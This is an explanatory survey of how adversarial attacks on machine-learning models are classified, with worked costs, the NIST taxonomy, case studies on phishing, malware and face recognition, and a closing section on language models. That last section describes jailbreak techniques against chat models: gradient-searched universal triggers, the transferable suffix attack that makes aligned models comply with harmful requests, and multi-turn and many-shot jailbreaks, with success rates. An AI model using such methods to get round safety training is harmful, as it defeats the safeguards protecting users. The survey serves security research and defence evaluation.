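The difference in access nearly vanishes as well. If the model returns raw scores, the attacker queries one input $x_0$ and then raises each feature by 1 in turn:

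$$w_i = s(x_0 + e_i) - s(x_0), \qquad b = s(x_0) - w^Tx_0.$$

Recovering the model takes one query per feature plus one, so 101 for the logistic classifier with 100 inputs. Starting from a score of 0.5, changing each feature gives either 0.6 or 0.4, which reveals a weight of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. If the model returns a probability $p$, the attacker first converts it to a score with $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After these queries, the attacker has the whole model and never needs to query it again.

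Two classes matter here. With more, even a linear model has a loss gradient that can turn:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_c.$$

The probabilities $p_j$ and the mixture of weight vectors both change as the input moves. The distinctions between the labels disappear again if the attacker uses the difference between two chosen scores, because that difference is linear.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. While an attack on the difference between two scores stays inside one region, extra steps don't improve it, and every picture in the region has the same best perturbation. Once the attack leaves that region, the gradient may change direction, which is why iterative attacks can do better. Different pictures usually lie in different regions, so a single perturbation usually can't be the best one for all of them. The gradient a black-box attacker measures at one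 picture is also no longer exact at the next, so the attacker has to query the model again.

### Preparing an attack and using it

A label can also change during a single attack, as with the trained generators of Baluja and Fischer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* lists them as iterative and white-box, which correctly describes the training, but the finished generator can be used without gradients or access to the target model.

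Each label is clearer when stated twice, once for preparing the attack and once for using it on a new input. The next table does this for three attacks.

| Attack | Stage | Gradient computations | What the result depends on | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Preparation | Many | Sample pictures | White-box |
| | Use | None | Not on the new input | None needed |
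| Trained generator | Preparation | Many | Training pictures | White-box |
| | Use | None, one pass through the generator | The new input | None needed |
| FGSM on a surrogate trained on the target's answers | Preparation | Many, to train the surrogate | The pictures sent to the target | Black-box, with queries |
| | Use | One, on the surrogate | The new input | None needed |

A single set of labels would describe both the generator and PGD as iterative, data-dependent and white-box. But the generator's owner needs the target's weights only during training, and could give the finished generator to someone who has never seen those weights. A PGD attacker needs the weights, or a copy, for every new picture.

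The surrogate attack is one-shot only if preparation isn't counted. If the attacker downloads a suitable model instead of training one, somebody else has already done most of that preparation.

### When universality is mistaken for black-box access

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) shows how easily two of the labels merge. Radio transmitters have small hardware flaws that slightly distort their signals. A neural network can be trained to recognise a device by these distortions, and a receiver can use it to decide which devices to trust. The researchers attacked such networks using ten transmitters for LoRa, a low-power radio standard.

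An attacker who lacks the input faces a different obstacle from one who lacks access to the model. Ma and colleagues write that FGSM and PGD need full knowledge of the victim, while a universal perturbation suits black-box attacks because it doesn't depend on the input. But their universal perturbation comes from DeepFool, which needs gradients just as FGSM does. They compute those gradients on a surrogate that the attacker has trained, and rely on the perturbation transferring to the victim. A surrogate could also replace the missing access for FGSM or PGD, which they left out of their black-box tests because each perturbation depends on its own input.

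A LoRa packet starts with eight identical signals called preambles. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker uses the first two to synchronise and must add the perturbation to the rest of the packet. There's hardly time to receive the signal, compute a gradient and transmit the result, so it makes sense to use a universal perturbation prepared in advance.

In a test with different transmitters, a different type of network as surrogate and imperfect timing, the attack made a convolutional network misidentify 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion). Random noise of the same power caused almost no errors. But Ma and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the network's processed input instead of sending it by radio, so the timing was simulated. Success also depended on the surrogate. With all ten original transmitters, success rates between different networks ranged from 49.4%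 to about 90%. The upper limit is the same as on CIFAR-10, because a strong perturbation makes every packet look like it came from one device, which is correct for a tenth of them.

Assion and colleagues' taxonomy would have treated universal scope, no knowledge of the model, and computation on a surrogate as separate properties. It also includes contextual scope, which falls between individual and universal, for perturbations that only have to work in certain situations, such as traffic in the snow.

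### When a universal perturbation is cheaper

The split between preparation and use also makes it possible to compare costs. Suppose an attacker makes a universal perturbation with 10 passes over 1,000 sample pictures and computes one gradient per picture in each pass. That takes 10,000 gradients, after which each new picture costs practically nothing. PGD with 40 steps needs no preparation but takes 40 gradients per picture. The costs are equal at

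$$\frac{10 \times 1{,}000}{40} = 250$$

pictures, and beyond that the universal attack is cheaper. Against FGSM, which needs one gradient per picture, it only becomes cheaper after 10,000. Against PGD with 10 random restarts it does so after 25. One gradient per picture and pass is a fair assumption for the batch method in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, but too low for the original algorithm, since DeepFool takes several steps per picture.

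The same calculation works for queries. A targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 11,550 queries per picture. A targeted YOQT perturbation takes 4 million queries, which at that rate would be enough to attack about 350 pictures individually. Both attacks limited perturbations to 0.05, but they targeted different networks.

These comparisons ignore differences in success rate, which can be large. YOQT's targeted perturbations worked on about half of all pictures, while the attack by Ilyas and colleagues worked on 99.2%. Ma and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks, with white-box access and equal perturbation power. On two of the networks, FGSM and PGD succeeded on nearly every packet, while the universal perturbation succeeded on about 80% of packets for one and 60% for the other.

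An attacker with the weights can try the universal perturbation first and run PGD only on the inputs where it fails. If the perturbation works on a share $r$ of inputs, this saves an average of $40r$ gradients per input, so the break-even point rises from 250 inputs to $250/r$. That is 313 inputs at a success rate of 80% and 417 at 60%.

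## From labels to a threat model

An attacker may try a universal perturbation first because it takes less compute, then fall back on PGD, while having the model's weights the whole time. The labels therefore describe an algorithm, and readers can infer from them only part of what its user knows and can do.

### What a label implies about the attacker

A defender can infer from a label the minimum an attacker needs. An iterative attack requires time for several rounds of computation. A data-dependent attack requires the attacker to see the input and then change it. A white-box attack requires gradients, though these can come from a surrogate model. The opposite labels imply lower requirements, but they don't rule out a more capable attacker. For example, a universal perturbation doesn't require seeing the input, but an attacker who can see it may still use one.

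Suppose an engineer finds an FGSM-altered picture in the logs. The engineer can conclude that the attacker saw the original picture and had the gradients of some model. The engineer can't conclude that the attacker was in a hurry, because the same person may come back next week with 1,000 steps of PGD.

To describe the attacker, the defender has to turn each label into questions.

| Labels | What the algorithm needs | Questions about the attacker |
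|---|---|---|
| One-shot or iterative | Time for one gradient or for many | How long does the attacker have to prepare, and how many attempts? |
| Data-dependent or universal | The input itself, or at most some sample inputs | Does the attacker see the input before the model does? Does the attacker perhaps create it? |
| White-box or black-box | Gradients, or only outputs, or nothing | Can the attacker get the weights, the scores or the label? Can the attacker get a surrogate? |

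The answers depend heavily on who makes the input. A phisher designs the web page and a malware author writes the program, so both see the input weeks in advance and can easily use a data-dependent attack. Someone who tampers with another person's radio signal or camera feed has only milliseconds to act, and may have to use a perturbation made earlier.

An attacker can also get a model's answers from another attacker. *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two attackers with different aims. One queries a model many times to find an adversarial example and normally discards the answers. The other wants to train a copy of the model and can use those answers to do it. The first can sell them to the second, or the two can share the cost of the queries. So even if a service limits each customer to a few hundred queries, an attacker may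 know far more than any single customer could learn.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, mainly by properties of the attacker.

| Dimension | Main options | FGSM on a classifier in use |
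|---|---|---|
| Stage of learning | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs, or extract private information | Cause wrong outputs |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, model, source code or test inputs; query access | Control of test inputs |
| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | White-box |

One of the six listed capabilities, "label limit", is really a restriction, meaning that an attacker who plants training examples can't choose their labels. An attack can also require several capabilities together. A backdoor attack, for example, usually requires control over both the training data and the input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input.

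Vassilev and colleagues define the levels of knowledge as follows:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers).
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to query the model.
- A gray-box attacker falls in between. This attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data, or might have data similar to the training data.

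By these definitions, someone who downloads a published model and runs FGSM on it is a gray-box attacker, because they don't have the training data. Yet the report's chapter on white-box evasion includes FGSM and requires only full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The difference doesn't matter for FGSM, which doesn't use the training data, but it does matter for an attacker who wants to train a surrogate.

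Vassilev and colleagues put universal perturbations in the same white-box chapter and call them a form of "functional attack", which the attacker optimises for a set of data instead of a single point. That placement fits the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which needs gradients, but not universal attacks that use only queries, such as those of Hogan and Kailkhura. Reading the chapter headings as definitions would repeat the radio researchers' mistake of treating universality as a matter of access.

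The taxonomy doesn't sort attacks by number of steps, so it has no category for one-shot attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe FGSM as a single iteration of gradient descent and mention that Kurakin and colleagues extended it to many iterations. Leaving out the step count makes sense in a taxonomy of attackers, because anyone who can compute one gradient can usually compute fifty, so the count seldom distinguishes kinds of attacker.

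NIST published an earlier version in January 2024, and the March 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Its status page lists corrections from April and June 2025 but no successor.

### One word for several attackers

Researchers use the words for access even less consistently. On a conference poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) collected definitions from security papers. In one paper, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, parameters and training data. In another, a white-box attacker has direct access to the model but not the training data. In a third, the term for almost the same attacker, who knows everything about the model except the training data, is gray-box.

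The meaning of "black-box" varies just as much. One definition excludes any access to surrogate datasets, while another allows the attacker ready-made local models for the same task. Such models can eliminate most of the queries an attacker needs, as they did for the Square Attack. Two papers that report results against a black-box attacker can therefore mean attackers of very different strength. Suya and colleagues avoid this problem by treating queries and auxiliary data as separate dimensions. A paper could also avoid it with a sentence that lists what the attacker has.

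### Testing against the worst case

Researchers test defences against attackers who have a company's model weights, although few outsiders do. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

Designers have repeatedly tested defences against weak attacks, and others have broken those defences with stronger ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences. Attacks also broke defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Common machine-learning algorithms lack general security proofs like those in some parts of cryptography, so a defence's credibility often depends on the strength of the attacks it has survived.

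Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. For example, if a service blurs each picture before classifying it, the attacker computes the gradient through the blur as well. Running standard PGD on the classifier alone would test the defence only against someone who doesn't know about the blur. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the best-known guidelines for such tests, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge before testing. By default, they assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and they allow only a small, easily replaced secret, such as a random key, to stay hidden.

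The guidelines also include checks on the test itself, several of which compare attacks with opposite labels. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. A white-box attack should beat a transferred one, since the attacker has strictly more information. A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and with an unlimited budget the attack should always succeed. If a check fails, the attack was probably run badly, and the tester shouldn't count the result as evidence of a strong defence.

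AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein (2020), automates part of this work. It combines four attacks and counts a picture as safe only if all of them fail:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f \text{ labels } a(x_i) \text{ correctly}\big].$$

Here $a$ runs over the attacks, $a(x_i)$ is the changed picture, and the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. If there are ten pictures, and one attack fools pictures 1 to 4 while another fools pictures 4 to 6, the robust accuracy is 40%, although neither attack alone would bring it below 60%.

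Two of the attacks are white-box versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third, also white-box, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, the Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs only the model's output scores, and it is included in case the gradients used by the other three are unreliable. The four are used together to represent a single attacker who has the weights.

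One of the PGD versions also replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_c$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 0 and −3, and the first class correct, the loss is $-5/8$. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves it at $-5/8$, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero, as it did for defensive distillation.

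Croce and Hein ran their attacks, called AutoAttack, on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It doesn't adapt to a new defence, so researchers still have to design an attack for it.

With a certified defence, the tester doesn't have to guess the best attack. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this gives provable robustness within an L2 limit for some of the test inputs. For those inputs, the guarantee holds whether the attack is one-shot or iterative, and whether or not the attacker has the weights. But it covers only changes within the chosen limit, which a sticker or a blurred logo can easily exceed.

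### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Critics accept that white-box tests reveal weaknesses, but doubt that real attackers behave as the tests assume. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to keep a change too small to notice, and found no compelling one. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker who can choose the input freely doesn't need a perturbation. If a classifier gets 1% of ordinary pictures wrong, trying them at random will produce an error after 100 attempts on average. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also says it is unclear how the standard threat model, which measures accuracy on a perturbed test set, applies to real deployments.

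According to their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The team, which included researchers from Meta and Norton, then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector in daily use. The detector uses deep learning to judge web pages by their appearance, and human analysts decide when it is uncertain.

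The researchers examined the uncertain cases from July 2022 by hand. Vassilev and colleagues give the number of cases as 4,600, while the slides give about 9,000; the two figures may refer to different stages of the sorting. Most of the phishing pages were hard for the detector to classify only because they resembled nothing in its training data. From the rest, the researchers picked out 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion, or about 2% of the 4,600.

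None of the 100 showed signs of optimisation. The phishers cropped, masked or blurred images, for example to make a company's logo harder to match, and some added patterns to the background. Apruzzese and colleagues note that these techniques are decades old and still get past a modern detector. Blurring a logo is a black-box attack, and it isn't data-dependent because the same blur can be applied to any logo. The labels "one-shot" and "iterative" don't apply, since nobody computed a gradient.

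The study can't show that attackers never use gradients, and it might have missed some who do for two reasons. First, it covered only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A strong gradient attack often produces a confident wrong answer, as FGSM did with the panda, so a page like that would never have reached the analysts. Second, the researchers judged the pages by eye, which works well for blurred logos but badly for faint noise. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't prove the claim in their title, and in their poster they call for forensic methods to identify adversarial examples after an attack.

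Their argument from cost is stronger. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. By query count, the winner was almost twice as efficient, but a criminal who wants to start earning might prefer the faster team. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

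One practitioner quoted on the poster thinks that optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious watermark. Universal attacks add the same perturbation to every input, so the perturbation is itself a watermark, and a defender who finds it once can search for it everywhere.

Attackers also face defenses other than the model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop attacks at scale, including those based on many queries. Deep learning is mainly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's output is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a model was involved. Estimating a gradient from such feedback would be very difficult.

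Other researchers have found similar obstacles in other settings. Earlier studies had reported attack success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) tested attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders don't have these systems' gradients and can't easily query them. The features also depend on one another. For instance, changing the number of packets usually changes the total number of bytes, whereas a pixel can be changed without affecting others.

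*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by arguing that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still run much the same search. Its attack uses gradients to find promising changes to a file, tries a number of them and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick the changes at random and do the rest the same way. Gradients mostly reduce the number of trials, so an attacker who makes enough random guesses may also be able to exploit a vulnerability that researchers find with gradients. The number of extra trials varies from system to system.

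The two sides mostly answer different questions. A white-box test measures how badly a model can fail, which matters if the weights leak, the company publishes them, or a designer claims that a defence works against every attacker. It doesn't predict well which attacks will come next month. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that only stops attackers with limited knowledge is also valuable, because such attackers are more common. Their argument is reasonable, provided the designer states the defence's limit.

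### A universal bypass of a malware detector

Vassilev and colleagues mention a universal attack on the security company Cylance's commercial malware detector, which researchers at Skylight Cyber found in 2019. The researchers learned from studying the product that it gave special treatment to files resembling a certain computer game. When they appended text strings from the game's program to malicious files, the detector rated many of these files as harmless. The attack was a demonstration, and Vassilev and colleagues report no criminal use of it.

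The universal label fits well because the same strings worked for many different files. A malware author has the files and could change each one separately, but a fixed set of strings makes this unnecessary.

The other two labels fit badly. The researchers computed no gradient, so the attack is neither one-shot nor iterative. They had the product on their own machine and examined how it computed its scores, so the attack isn't black-box either, and "gray-box" in the NIST sense is the closest description. Skilled analysts were needed to find the strings, but anyone can append them without access to the detector.

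The usual limit on perturbation size, such as an epsilon of 8/255, doesn't suit attacks on programs, because it rules out adding data but allows small changes to any byte. Extra data at the end of a program normally doesn't affect how it runs, so the attacker can add as much as the detector will accept. Changing an arbitrary byte in the middle, however, might crash the program. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, for this reason, attacks designed for images often produce impossible examples in security applications.

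### A face-recognition gate

Consider an office door that opens when a camera recognises an employee. The software calculates a similarity $s_j(x)$ between the camera picture $x$ and the stored photograph of each employee $j$, and opens the door if

$$\max_j s_j(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. An intruder needs to raise only one of the similarities above $\tau$, and can choose the employee who already looks most like them. Someone trying to get past a camera that searches for wanted people has to keep every $s_j$ below $\tau$. A thief who wants one particular person's bank account must raise the similarity for that person. The same pair of printed glasses could serve all three purposes, but each requires a different optimisation.

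The intruder may get only one attempt before a guard notices, so the glasses should work the first time. A single-step attack would therefore be a poor choice.

It's harder to decide whether the attack is data-dependent. The intruder knows their own face but not the exact picture the camera will take, because light, angle and distance vary. They can photograph themselves in many conditions and optimise the glasses for all the photographs together, much as Brown and colleagues averaged over positions and rotations. The glasses are then universal across pictures of one person but may fail on anyone else.

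The intruder probably has no access to the gate's model. Querying it means standing in front of the camera, so the realistic options are to use a surrogate model or, if the intruder can buy one, a copy of the same commercial software. With a copy, the attack would be white-box, even though the intruder can see only whether the gate opens.

Real fraud has been much simpler. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of others. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These people were alone with their own cameras, so nobody was there to notice a mask. At a guarded door, a mask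 would attract more attention than a pair of odd glasses.

### What the labels leave out

Both cases depend on facts that none of the three labels covers. One is the attacker's goal, which usually extends beyond the model. A phisher has to fool the detector and then the victim. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to judge 15 screenshots of web pages each, about half of them genuine. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected, and people recognised these more easily than ordinary phishing. These phishers had apparently got past the detector but become less likely to fool their victims. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably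 more alert than people are at home.

The same study shows why the size of a change is a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Yuan, Hao and colleagues also made their own evasive pages, using four methods. People noticed added typos more often than a new background image, although the background changed far more of the screen. An L-infinity or L2 norm would rank the two in the wrong order. A threat model should therefore state which kinds of change the attacker can make and who or what might notice them.

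An attack in the physical world must also withstand printing, changes in weather and capture by a camera. A perturbation that works on a stored image file may disappear in a photograph taken from ten metres away. Vassilev and colleagues point out that object detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, because a detector processes many regions of different sizes and the attacker has to succeed in all the relevant ones.

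Then there is the cost of failure. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, brings in $V$ when it succeeds, costs $L$ when it fails, and takes $C$ to prepare, its expected profit is

$$pV - (1-p)L - C.$$

Suppose getting through the office door is worth \$10,000, and failing costs \$5,000 on average because of the risk of arrest. A free, ready-made patch that works 20% of the time then loses \$2,000 per attempt. Custom glasses that cost \$1,000 and work 70% of the time gain \$4,500. For a phisher the numbers look quite different. If a successful page earns \$10 and a blocked one costs 5 cents, even a free trick that works 2% of the time makes about 15 cents per page. The phisher has little reason to learn about gradients, while the intruder has a good one. (All these amounts are invented.)

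An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. An attacker may have downloaded the classifier's weights without knowing that the service blurs every picture first, or may have read about the blur in the company's documentation without having the weights. The broad NIST sense of "white-box" includes knowledge of the defences, but the narrower sense of having gradients doesn't.

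A usable threat model for the phishing detector might describe an attacker who wants a fake bank page to stay online for a day and fool customers. The attacker writes the page and can change anything that customers won't notice. They don't know which detector is in use, see only whether browsers block the page, and lose 5 cents each time the detector catches them. They could blur the logo, or run 1,000 steps of PGD on a surrogate for every page.

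## The labels applied to language models

A phisher who runs PGD on a screenshot can make any pixel slightly brighter or darker. If a language model reads the page's text instead, the phisher can't make such small changes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and the phisher can only keep a token, such as "bank", or replace it with another.

### Gradients over tokens

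A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, just as for pixels. But a sign step from one token's embedding almost always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token.

Attackers therefore use the gradient to rank the available replacements. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token at position $i$ and $e'$ is that of a candidate, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

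$$L(e') - L(e_i) \approx (e' - e_i)^T\, \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the output the attacker wants, so the best candidates have the most negative values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three positions, there are 150,000 possible single replacements. Trying them all would take 150,000 forward passes per example, while one backward pass gives an estimate for each.

The ranking can be wrong. Suppose embeddings have two entries, the current word is at $(0, 0)$, and the loss, counted from its current value, is

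$$L(e) = -2e_1 + e_2 + 1.5\,(e_1^2 + e_2^2).$$

The gradient at the current word is $(-2, 1)$. The estimated change is $-2$ for a word at $(1, 0)$ and $-1.5$ for a word at $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the first word ranks higher. The true changes are $-0.5$ and $-0.75$, so the second word is better. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then run the model on them.

With images, an attacker can make the linear estimate more accurate by taking smaller steps, but this isn't possible with text because the distance between two tokens is fixed. Replacing one token also changes the gradient at all the other positions. An attacker could imitate FGSM by computing the gradient once and replacing every token with its top-ranked candidate, but this would rarely be enough, and the best-known attacks on text recompute the gradient many times.

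### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short token sequences that make a model give a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. In their notation, the attacker looks for the trigger

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tilde y, f(t_{adv}; t))\big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is the wanted output and $t$ is a text from the dataset. This is the universal perturbation from image attacks, with added words in place of added pixel values. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, ranked the replacements, tested the best ones on the batch, and repeated. They also tried a version of PGD that takes a small step in the embedding space and then moves to the nearest word, but it converged more slowly.

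The next table shows the accuracy of two kinds of classifier. One judges whether a film review is positive or negative. The other judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For this second kind, the attacker adds one word to the second sentence, and the figures are for ESIM, one of three models tested, with the most effective word in each class.

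| Inputs attacked | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 3 words | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative reviews | 3 words | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Entailment pairs | 1 word | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Neutral pairs | 1 word | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Contradiction pairs | 1 word | 86.3% | 73.3% |

Attacks on text have no epsilon, so the length of the trigger serves as the perturbation budget. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, a three-word trigger to 29.1% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

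A limit on length doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. If someone adds "amazing" to a bad review, a person might also hesitate over the label. Wallace and colleagues therefore banned words that express a sentiment. They had no such rule for sentence pairs, where the most effective trigger was a negative pronoun, which arguably changes the sentence's meaning. However, a noun with no negative meaning lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1% on all three models, so a change of meaning can't be the main explanation.

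A better explanation is that the models had learned accidental patterns in their training data. The trigger words appear unusually often in the second sentence of pairs with the target label. When Wallace and colleagues picked three words by counting alone, each lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%. An attacker who had the dataset but not the model could have done nearly as well as one who had the model's gradients.

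They also attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. They placed a trigger containing a false answer in front of the paragraph, and counted the attack as a success only if the model returned exactly that answer. They computed the triggers on BiDAF and tried them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently.

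| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

Transfer was very uneven. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% for "why" questions, but the researchers got it by removing tokens from the trigger one at a time, querying the ELMo model, and keeping the shortened version that worked best. Those queries make it a query-based black-box attack rather than transfer alone.

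The models seemed to choose the false answer largely because it was the right type, such as a name for a "who" question. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on BiDAF 96% of the time for "why" questions and 100% of the time for the other three question types.

Their last target was GPT-2, which continues a text. They couldn't force one exact continuation for every input, so they aimed for a type of content, racist statements. With a trigger of six tokens, 63 of 100 continuations contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger also produced such statements 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, which they hadn't used to find it.

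The search for a trigger is iterative, universal and white-box, but using the finished trigger requires no access to the model. "Universal" has a narrow meaning here, because each trigger is made for one class or one type of question in one dataset.

Most of these triggers are also easy to spot because they read as nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presents triggers that look natural to people and still work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim and notes that simple heuristics can detect the 2019 kind of trigger.

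### The suffix attack

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could make such models comply by adding a computed string of tokens after a request, without changing the request itself.

The attack is iterative because the search repeatedly computes gradients and tests candidates after each computation. It is universal because the attacker optimises one suffix for many requests together. The search is white-box and uses open models, namely two sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. Trying the resulting suffix on a closed service is a black-box transfer attack.

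Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. On closed models, they report success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. They suggest that the suffixes worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT outputs. If so, Vicuna was in effect a surrogate trained on the target's outputs.

These figures describe services as they were in mid-2023 and may not hold for later models. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the suffix attack in a newer benchmark, but tests it only on five models whose weights the researchers had, so the results don't measure its transfer to closed services.

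### What "one-shot" means in a conversation

For chatbots, "one-shot" can also mean that an attack takes place in a single message rather than over a conversation. Hong and colleagues distinguish single-turn attacks from multi-turn ones, which spread a request over several messages or escalate gradually. They also separate a conversation from a series of queries. An attacker may query the model hundreds of times while searching for a prompt, but if each query starts a new conversation, the attack is still single-turn.

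The suffix attack requires computing many gradients but takes only one turn of conversation. Someone can also persuade a chatbot to do something over ten turns without computing any gradients.

"One-shot" has another meaning in "one-shot prompting", where the prompt contains one worked example of the task, called a "shot", before the actual question. Some attacks fill a long message with examples of a model answering harmful requests. An attack with 100 such examples would be 100-shot in the prompting sense, even though it takes one turn and may use no gradient.

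### What "universal" covers

As with image attacks, "universal" may mean that an attack works across inputs (here, requests), across models, or both. Zou and colleagues distinguish the two in their title, which calls the attacks "universal and transferable". Wallace and colleagues also use "universal" only for inputs and treat transfer to other models as a separate finding.

Hong and colleagues use "universal" differently. They limit their benchmark to "universal methods", meaning methods whose logic applies to many target models. Such a method can generate a new prompt for every request, which makes the attack data-dependent in Liu and colleagues' terms.

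### Who counts as a white-box attacker

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients, so its developer can't treat white-box access as an unlikely worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports PGD attacks on the input images of two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about pictures. LLaVA was more accurate on clean pictures but lost more accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbations.

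Access also depends on how the attacker uses the model. Hong and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 among their six black-box models because they reached it through an API, even though its weights are public. The other five are closed.

The meaning of gray-box, the middle category, is even less settled. Hong and colleagues call an attacker gray-box if the model reveals limited signals such as token probabilities. The NES attack on image classifiers would be gray-box by that definition because it needs the probability of a class, but its designers call it black-box. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) instead uses gray-box for an attacker who knows one component of the model. Multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, often combine a private language model with a published image encoder. In one of the paper's examples, researchers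 optimised pictures on open image encoders, and Google's chatbot Bard then described the pictures wrongly.

Results from open models carry over only partly. Hong and colleagues ran the same 16 black-box attacks on their five white-box models and on six models they reached through an API. On average, the attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one for 21.2% of requests on the white-box models and 20.4% on the API models, a difference within the margin of error. But the ranking of the attacks changed. GPTFuzzer was the strongest attack on all five white-box models but on only one of the six API models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) concludes that a gap remains on the leading closed models for attacks that use diffusion models to generate the adversarial input.

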